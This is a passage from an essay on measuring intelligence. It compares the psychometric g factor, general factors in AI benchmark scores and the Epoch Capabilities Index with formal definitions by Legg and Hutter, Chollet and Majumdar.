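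Defenders of *g* rely mainly on what it predicts. Krakauer reports that *g* strongly predicts education, job performance and health, and that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95. These findings are good evidence against the idea that *g* is an accident of one set of questions, but they don't answer Gould's charge of reification. In Thomson's model, a person's total of good elements would also predict success at any job that uses many of them, and the general factors from two long sets of tests would correlate highly because each set would cover most of the elements.

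A loading describes differences between people, but it sounds like a fact about one mind, which is partly why it is tempting to reify *g*. When *g* accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in a vocabulary test, differences in *g* account for that share of the differences between people's scores, not for 64 per cent of what happens in somebody's mind when they define a word. Test-takers have to understand the instructions to score at all, for instance, but if they all can, this ability adds nothing to the correlations. Factor analysis could therefore miss the mechanisms that matter most to human intelligence, because every healthy person has them. Conversely, differences in schooling may affect children's scores on every test and so contribute to *g*, although schooling isn't an ability.

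For the same reason, finding a general factor in each of two populations doesn't mean they can be compared on one scale. Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice. If the evidence is sound, mice that are good at one task tend to be good at others, but we can't infer from this how a mouse compares with a person.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers can apply the same method to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a test. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. Either each benchmark measures a separate ability, with no correlation between them, or a single ability explains everything the benchmarks share. The first is certainly wrong, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation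 of 0.73. Correlations between benchmarks on different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, were nearly as high as those between benchmarks on the same subject.

Krakauer's analysis, published in April 2026, found the largest general factor. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component captured 90 per cent of the variation among those 19. A month earlier, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since ten tests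 that all measure the same thing provide less information than their number suggests.

Earlier studies mostly agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) filled in missing scores with estimates and found that the first component accounted for about half the variation. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on eight kinds of task in Danish and found that one component accounted for 75 per cent. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac used 12 tests on what Krakauer says were 591 models, and their general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent. One factor alone fitted their data poorly, so they added a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Krakauer says they preferred to call the general factor "achievement", because the tests seemed to measure what models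 had learned and gave little evidence of an ability to handle new problems. Chollet similarly complains that developers can produce skill by using enough training data.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their sample was small, with 29 models according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), but it included models trained in quite different ways. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were the best at language modelling, which means predicting the next piece of a text, but were mediocre at comprehension and reasoning. The largest InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, were far ahead at reasoning. A factor describes differences among the models in a sample, so a more varied sample can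 easily yield more factors. The single factor may have become so strong later because developers adopted similar methods.

### How much of the factor is the passage of time

Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases, even if they measure unrelated skills. Gould's turtle illustrates the same problem, and Epoch AI raises it about its own correlations. Two models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, but models released within a few months of each other may not.

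In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in scores on each benchmark. He removed this trend by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The share of variation explained by the first component then fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive. So a model that does better than expected for its date in mathematics usually does so in programming too, and the factor doesn't just reflect progress over time.

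Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. He admits that four models are too few to confirm the change. By that time, the best models were also close to the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, which left little variation to correlate. The 75 per cent factor among 156 models doesn't suggest a collapse either.

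Krakauer's other evidence for hidden specialisation comes from subtracting the general factor from the models' scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then turn negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that the general factor was masking specialised groups of abilities. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so once he subtracts it, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and if one is high, the others have to be lower. Five such remainders have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

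Within the remainders, competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming, at 0.53. School arithmetic correlates negatively with graduate-level science, at −0.80. This suggests that models of equal overall strength differ in whether they are better at hard reasoning or at routine step-by-step work. The effect is small, since the second component captured only about 7 per cent of the variation.

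### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to turn the common factor into a single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because it aims to capture a broad underlying capability and not particular skills. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper written with researchers from Google DeepMind. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale, together with a slope $a_b$ for how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is then

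$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks, a much weaker one almost none and a much stronger one almost all. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. The method can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models' scores link the tests they did take. It can also follow progress over many years, even though each benchmark eventually becomes too easy.

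The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The highest scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months. At the usual rate, the gain would have been about 18 points.

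The formula implies that a model with a higher capability than another should score higher on every benchmark, apart from chance. It therefore can't represent a model that is better than another at mathematics but worse at computer tasks. Epoch AI finds that the predicted scores match the real ones very well, which is evidence that the assumption of a single capability is roughly true of the models it has tested. The assumption isn't exactly true, and Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being excellent in its own field. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the index range from 0.46 to 0.96.

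A high index value doesn't show that a model can do a person's job, because the index compares models with other models, and its zero and units aren't based on human performance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two named in the title, which have the highest index values of any model.

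### Strong models that fail easy questions

People usually find it odd when a system is brilliant at one task but bad at another that seems much easier. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this unevenness in models that can now contribute to formally verified progress on famous mathematical problems. Their test has 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

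Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the whole family, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6 per cent.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. Someone who is right 97 per cent of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would give them the same repeated test. The questions also aren't a random sample of easy tasks. The researchers began with failures that had spread on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong and the mistake would look absurd to a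 human. The questions are therefore good for finding weaknesses, but they can't show how common those weaknesses are.

The kinds of mistakes the models made are better evidence that their abilities are uneven. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The models are much worse at perceiving images than their other abilities would suggest.

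Models can have uneven abilities and still show a strong general factor. If three models scored 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 50, 40 and 30 in vision, all three would be far worse at vision, but the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. Factor analysis would find one factor and miss the shared weakness, because the factor describes only how the models differ from one another. It is therefore a mistake to cite the factor as evidence that models are equally good at everything, or to cite a model's miscounting of coffee mugs as evidence that there is no factor.

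### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale can rank all intelligent beings. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses follow a human pattern and "strange" if they don't, and they expect AI to be strange. They accept that general intelligence exists, as an ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they see no principled way to decide how much each of the very many goals and environments should count.

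To produce a single score, someone would have to divide all thinking into types of task, give each type a weight and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this might give a system a score of 3.56, but that an equally reasonable choice of weights would give a very different score. For example, working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of complex processing and seems to need intelligence, but it isn't obvious that vision belongs to the same ability as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude much of what people's minds do, but if we include it, we have to decide how much weight to give it relative to word puzzles.

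They argue that using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. We could fail a test based on what dolphins do well. We learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Almost all our plans would fail in most places in the universe, including the deep sea and the middle of the sky.

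Chilson and Schwitzgebel are also doubtful about giving IQ tests to machines. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and hardly anyone thinks this alone shows human-level general intelligence. Skill at these puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities in people, but they point out that this is at best a correlation within one species, and there is no reason to expect it to hold in a system built differently. For the same reason, they don't think one absurd mistake shows that a machine lacks general intelligence.

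The argument that rankings depend on how the tests are weighted is right in some cases but not in others. Suppose a person scores 95 in vision and 30 on a graduate science exam, while a model scores 55 and 90. If vision counts for 70 per cent of the total, the person is ahead by 75.5 to 65.5. If it counts for 30 per cent, the model is ahead by 79.5 to 49.5. But an older model that scores 45 and 80 would rank below the newer one with any weights, because it is behind on both tests.

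Abilities correlate so strongly among today's AI models that different ways of weighting the abilities will usually rank the models in about the same order. A common factor therefore makes a single scale reasonable within the group in which researchers found it. A comparison between a model and a person is more likely to depend on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly accept that some comparisons don't depend on them, since they say that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure.

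### Measuring generality instead

Dhar and colleagues proposed in November 2025 that AI researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They reject the belief in a hidden ability and also *stability*, the assumption that some fixed set of tasks will always be a good test of intelligence. Developers train their models to do well on well-known tests, which makes those tests less informative over time. As evidence that tests of "intelligence" mislead, the researchers show that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, differ from the same models' ratings on LMArena, where users compare models' answers.

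An average score isn't enough for them either. Two models could have the same average although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore arrange tasks by their difficulty $h$ and plot the average success of a model $M$ at each level, written $\psi_M(h)$. They then calculate how widely the model's successes spread around their average difficulty, $\bar h_M$, and define generality as the inverse of that spread:

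$$\Gamma_M=\left(\int_0^\infty \psi_M(h)\,(h-\bar h_M)^2\,dh\right)^{-1/2}$$

A model with a high $\Gamma_M$ succeeds at the easier tasks, and its success rate drops cleanly as tasks get harder. A model that fails at random easy tasks and succeeds at some very hard ones has a low $\Gamma_M$. The measure captures something people want from a general system, since a machine is easier to trust if we can predict where it will fail.

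However, the formula can give a lower generality score to a model that can do more. Suppose one model does every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another does every task up to difficulty 4. The second model's successes are more spread out, so its $\Gamma_M$ is eight times lower, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. Deciding which model is more general in the ordinary sense therefore also requires a separate measure of the highest difficulty each model can handle.

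The difficulty measure $h$ also depends on who is solving the task. Dhar and colleagues tie it to the resources needed to solve a task, but people and models need very different resources for the same one. Counting mugs would be near the bottom of a human scale, and a graduate science exam would be near the top. Some of those positions would be reversed on a scale based on how hard tasks are for models, and a model whose results look scattered on the human scale might look orderly on that one. Replacing "intelligence" with "generality" removes the claim about a hidden ability, but researchers still have to choose which tasks count and how to order them.

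### One ability or one way of building models

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, as Spearman's and Thomson's models produce the same table.

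The contingent explanation deserves serious consideration. Krakauer points out that AI models aren't independent of one another the way people in a psychologist's sample roughly are. Developers train them on overlapping internet text, design each one to improve on the last, and know which benchmarks other people will use to judge it. Krakauer removed the effect of release date, but that doesn't remove these influences. Two models from the same month may differ greatly in how much computing power and data their developers could afford, and a richer developer can buy better performance on everything.

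Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world, in which no single ability governs everything, in its second component. This weaker pattern separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The five models that showed it most strongly were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the joke name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that act for their users, and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI admits that this is weak evidence because the component was barely distinguishable from noise. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would hardly need if one ability lay behind all performance.

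On the other hand, the early history of language models looks more like the deep world. Developers trained them only to predict the next piece of text, with little selection of what the text was about, and the models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks without separate work on each one. But a huge collection of text contains examples of translation, arithmetic, argument and much else, so the models may have learned many skills from it at once. That would be closer to Thomson's many elements than to Spearman's single quantity.

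AI researchers could settle whether one ability lies behind many test scores more easily than psychologists can, because they can run experiments that are impossible with people. They could train two models with the same design and the same amount of computing power, leave all the mathematics out of one model's training data, and see which other scores fall. Or they could give a finished model extra training in one subject and test it on something unlike anything in its training data. Epoch AI suggests a version of the second test but notes that outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are new to it.

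A few numbers can predict today's models' results on untried tasks fairly well, as realism requires, at least on the kinds of benchmark that developers already use. The factor analyses can't show that a real process lies behind those numbers, because the same correlations would appear if the models shared only large budgets and similar training data.

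## A definition meant for every possible agent

A general factor describes differences within one group of test-takers, so it can't show how a fly, a chess program and a person compare. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to measure any system on one absolute scale, whatever its senses, body or hardware. They couldn't use an IQ-style score because it only gives a person's position relative to other people, and among machines the comparison group would change with every new model.

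### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) works from six published definitions, and their longer paper a year later begins with ten. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", W. V. Bingham as the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg as skill in achieving whatever you want in life.

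Legg and Hutter found three common features in definitions of intelligence. An agent interacts with an environment outside itself, it can succeed or fail there, and it has to learn because it doesn't know in advance what it will meet. They combined these features into one sentence, which says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

The agreement among the ten definitions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Legg and Hutter chose definitions that take "a similar perspective". D. K. Simonton's already mentions "a wide range of environments". They discussed other definitions separately, and dismissed Lewis Terman's, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", because it leaves abstract thinking undefined. A. Anastasi had written that intelligence is "not a single, unitary ability" but the combination of abilities that a particular culture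 requires. Legg and Hutter replied that culture is part of an agent's environment. Their reply accounts for culture but doesn't address Anastasi's claim that intelligence isn't a single ability.

Their sentence defines intelligence by results. Reasoning, planning and memory count only because they help an agent succeed, and an agent might succeed by means that no human has. The definition therefore doesn't include the realist claim that intelligence is the same process everywhere, and Minsky could have accepted the definition while insisting that many processes produce success. It still assumes the realist claim that researchers can meaningfully rank all systems, and the mathematics is an attempt to show how.

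### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions and observations. An environment is $\mu$ (mu), $E$ is the set of all environments included in the test, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's final score. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is how well the agent does in one environment, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight given to that environment. We multiply the two for each environment, and $\Sigma$ means that we add up the results.

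The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, twice as often as always guessing none or always guessing two. An agent that noticed a bias in the coins would change its guess. The environment determines what earns a reward, so it includes the goal.

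$V(\pi,\mu)$ is the agent's expected total reward over an unlimited future. To define it, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to compare early rewards with later ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to get 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it is behind by 900 to 936. The usual solution is to shrink later rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so each environment has its own way of spreading rewards over time.

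Apart from this limit, $E$ contains every environment a computer could simulate, including those with random events, if a program can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics falls outside this class.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, and justified this by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If a question on an intelligence test is what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Marking only 10 as correct rewards a preference for simple patterns, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward it too.

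$K(\mu)$, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of an environment, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. For most long random strings, no program is much shorter than the string itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8 and one of complexity 5 has a weight of 1/32. Under the no free lunch theorem, no method beats any other when all problems count equally. The theorem does not apply to this measure because the weights are unequal.

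*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simple environments more weight. Occam's razor is advice for someone who doesn't know which explanation is true, but in the formula it also determines how often the simple explanation is true, because simple environments carry most of the weight. Agents that favour simplicity therefore score well by construction, whether or not the world they will work in is simple.

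### From Deep Blue to AIXI

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment, but Legg and Hutter could compare some simple agents by reasoning about how they would score. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. They rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation.

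The crude learner improves if it also remembers the previous turn, and improves again if it looks two turns ahead. Legg and Hutter illustrate the benefit of looking ahead with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn. Climbing gives none, but sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times the reward for resting, so an agent that considers only its next reward never climbs on purpose.

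They were less sure where people would rank. Because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, they suggested that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some machine-learning algorithms. In 2007 no such algorithm could hold a conversation or run a household. A measure that ranked one close to a person would not measure what most people mean by intelligence.

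The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. At each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far. It gives each a probability based on how simple the environment is and how well it fits that history. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI, so its top score is expected. Nobody could build AIXI, because it needs the exact values of $K$ and a search through endless futures.

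Legg and Hutter accept that $\Upsilon$ isn't a practical test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every pattern, but a definition based on a fixed list of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a tester could estimate $\Upsilon$ from a sample of environments without treating the sample as the definition.

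*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the measure also doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They also accept that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would be highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Ryle would probably have treated the table like his well-made clock and credited whoever wrote it.

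### How a ranking can reverse

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore define $K$ relative to a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a language. If the language has a built-in command for chess, a program that describes chess can be very short.

Suppose there are only two environments, a card game (A) and a maze (B), and two agents with these scores:

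| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Card game (A) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Maze (B) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On one reference machine, the card game has complexity 3 and the maze has complexity 5. The totals are then

$$\Upsilon(1)=\tfrac{0.9}{8}+\tfrac{0.2}{32}\approx 0.119\qquad \Upsilon(2)=\tfrac{0.3}{8}+\tfrac{0.8}{32}\approx 0.063$$

Another machine has a convenient command for mazes and none for cards, so the complexities are swapped. Agent 1 now scores about 0.053 and agent 2 about 0.109, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed. Agent 1 is ahead in the card game by exactly as much as it is behind in the maze, so the ranking depends only on which environment has the shorter program.

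Legg and Hutter describe $K$ as "nearly independent" of the reference machine. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter in a program of a million bits. But the environments with the shortest programs have the most weight in $\Upsilon$, and a few bits can change their weights greatly. In the example, each complexity changes by only two bits, which multiplies one weight by four and divides the other by four.

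Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of reference machine can change agents' relative intelligence, but they also write that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

### How far the reference machine matters

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigated how large these changes can be. Using a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less, they proved that:

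- an AIXI built with one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights;
- for any AIXI, some machine sets weights under which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1;
- any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some machine.

The proof of the second result uses an environment that never gives any reward if an agent's first action is the same as AIXI's, and always gives full reward if it is different. A computer could simulate this environment, so some reference machine assigns it 99.9 per cent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

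The other two results depend on a difference between predicting and acting. Someone who predicts a sequence sees the right answer after every guess, so a bad initial assumption causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that makes AIXI almost certain, from the start, that departing from some arbitrary routine leads to "hell", where it never receives reward again. Following the routine never tests this belief, so AIXI never gets evidence against it. It will depart from the routine only if the routine yields almost no reward. In a row of slot machines, it could play the same one forever as long as that one sometimes paid out.

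*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws the same contrast between prediction, where a theorem limits how much harm a change of machine can do, and AIXI, for which there can be no such theorem. Even for prediction, the limit may be loose. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the guarantee keeps its form when the machine changes, but its constants can grow exponentially with the length of the translator.

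Leike and Hutter also undermined a defence of AIXI that doesn't involve weights. Hutter had proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, because if one agent does better than another in some environment, there is always a different environment where it does worse. So for any two agents that perform differently, some reference machine will reverse their ranking. One AI model can outrank another on a finite list of tests whatever the weights, but this is impossible across all computable environments.

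### Looking for a natural machine

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such strange machines. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on how highly intelligent agents rank, and they reported that the order of their own simple agents didn't change much across natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are "unnatural".

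The difficulty is defining "natural". Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines by examining how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another proposal is to admit only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, which someone would still have to choose. Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that this rule wouldn't exclude much. A bad machine can make AIXI follow a routine until its expected reward falls below one in a thousand, yet programs for the standard machine need only be about ten bits longer to run on it. The translator in the other direction mostly has to describe the standard machine and the routine, and a routine such as "do nothing" has a very short description. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) only partly answers the question of which machines are natural.

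Researchers could instead agree on a reference machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that, for prediction, the specific choice matters little if everyone adopts the same minimal machine. A shared machine would also give everyone the same ranking of agents, but that ranking would still depend on the convention, because a different machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Measuring in feet instead of metres, by contrast, never changes which of two tables is longer.

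According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers who work with Kolmogorov complexity normally rely only on theorems that hold for every universal machine. No ranking of two agents that perform differently would meet that standard.

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test is narrower and avoids part of the problem. It asks people to complete sequences such as "a, d, g, j", and their results have been sensible. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so a modest change of reference machine is unlikely to affect which answer is right. However, the test only covers finding patterns, and Legg and Hutter criticise it because the test-taker never has to act on an environment.

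Many practical comparisons between agents may give the same result on every machine that a sensible person would choose. But people decide which machines are sensible, so ranking agents by $\Upsilon$ still depends on human judgement about which environments matter. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects a single absolute scale for a different reason: human intelligence, the best example of general intelligence we have, is specialised. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run well probably also tend to swim and throw well, so their results would show a general factor. But even a very fit person couldn't survive on Venus. The human body can do many things that life on the African savanna didn't require, such as playing basketball or climbing Everest, and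 Chollet thinks the mind is general in the same limited way.

Some puzzles show these limits. People come close to the best answer when they look for the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated *scope*, meaning a set of tasks on which to judge a system. He recommends tasks that matter to people because we can't yet assess any others meaningfully.

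Chollet also objects to judging intelligence by performance alone, since developers can raise performance with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Fast learners score somewhat higher on $\Upsilon$, because slow learners miss rewards, but the score isn't adjusted for what an agent knew at the start. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent could come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's early moves in a table.

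Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills makes that deduction:

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. $P$ measures how much of the shortest good solution the system contained before training, and $E$ measures the relevant new information it received during training. $GD$, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of the solution that the system would still lack if it had only its starting knowledge and the shortest program that handles the training perfectly.

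Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first system is twice as intelligent on this task.

Chollet gives simplicity a different role from the one it has in $\Upsilon$. Suppose −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 is also true, this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. A program may therefore need to keep information to handle new cases, even if the shortest program that fits the earlier examples would leave it out.

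The definition is hard to apply because $GD$, $P$ and $E$ all depend on Kolmogorov complexity. It also depends on the reference machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two complexities, so changing the language can alter the ratio greatly. If another language adds 50 bits to both complexities, a ratio of 10/100 (0.1) becomes 60/150 (0.4). Choosing a language with very little built-in information would reduce the problem, but that choice would still be a convention.

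Whoever sets the test also has to choose the tasks and their values, and Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". Making this choice openly is an advantage over $\Upsilon$, where the choice of a reference machine also decides which tasks count most but looks like a technical detail. Chollet presents the formula as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition of intelligence.

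### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar argued that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Once these are specified, a system has to meet nine requirements to count as an AGI, including breadth, learning, transfer between tasks and robustness. Breadth means reaching a set standard on all but a small share of the tasks.

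Majumdar argues that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. This shows that whether a system counts as an AGI can depend on the distribution, but nobody would test generality with a single task. The proof doesn't show that two varied and realistic selections of tasks would give different results.

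Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy generality. The proof supports less than this, because it requires a change larger than the share of failures that the standard allows. A small change matters when a system is already near that limit, as with any pass mark. Suppose a system may fail 5 per cent of its tasks. If it currently fails none, it still qualifies after 1 per cent of the tasks are replaced with impossible ones. If it already fails 4.5 per cent, the same change raises its failure rate to about 5.5 per cent, and it no longer qualifies.

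Majumdar doesn't cite Legg and Hutter, but $\Upsilon$ is in effect a proposal for one distribution that suits every purpose, in which simple environments are the most common. Leike and Hutter's results count against that proposal, because each reference machine gives a different distribution.

A property can be real even if it is relative. Whether a plant is hardy depends on the climate, but calling it hardy can still be true and useful because a gardener's listeners know roughly which climate the gardener means. Similarly, people who say that humans have general intelligence usually have the tasks of human life in mind. Majumdar's argument counts against claims of generality that are supposed to hold whatever the tasks are, and it gives anyone who predicts AGI a reason to say which tasks they mean.

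### What each definition keeps and drops

All three definitions are technical senses of the word. Philosophers call the deliberate replacement of a vague concept with an exact one *explication*, and it normally preserves only part of the everyday meaning.

| Definition | What it keeps from the everyday word | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments | Intelligence belongs to the agent as a whole, comes in degrees, extends to animals and helps in unfamiliar situations | Comparison with one's peers; allowance for what the agent already knew; interest in how it produces its behaviour; people's views about which problems are worth solving |
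| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills within a scope | Learning quickly, as in Hand's account of intelligence as an aptitude; allowance for background; people's views about which tasks matter | Calling someone intelligent without naming a set of tasks; credit for being knowledgeable |
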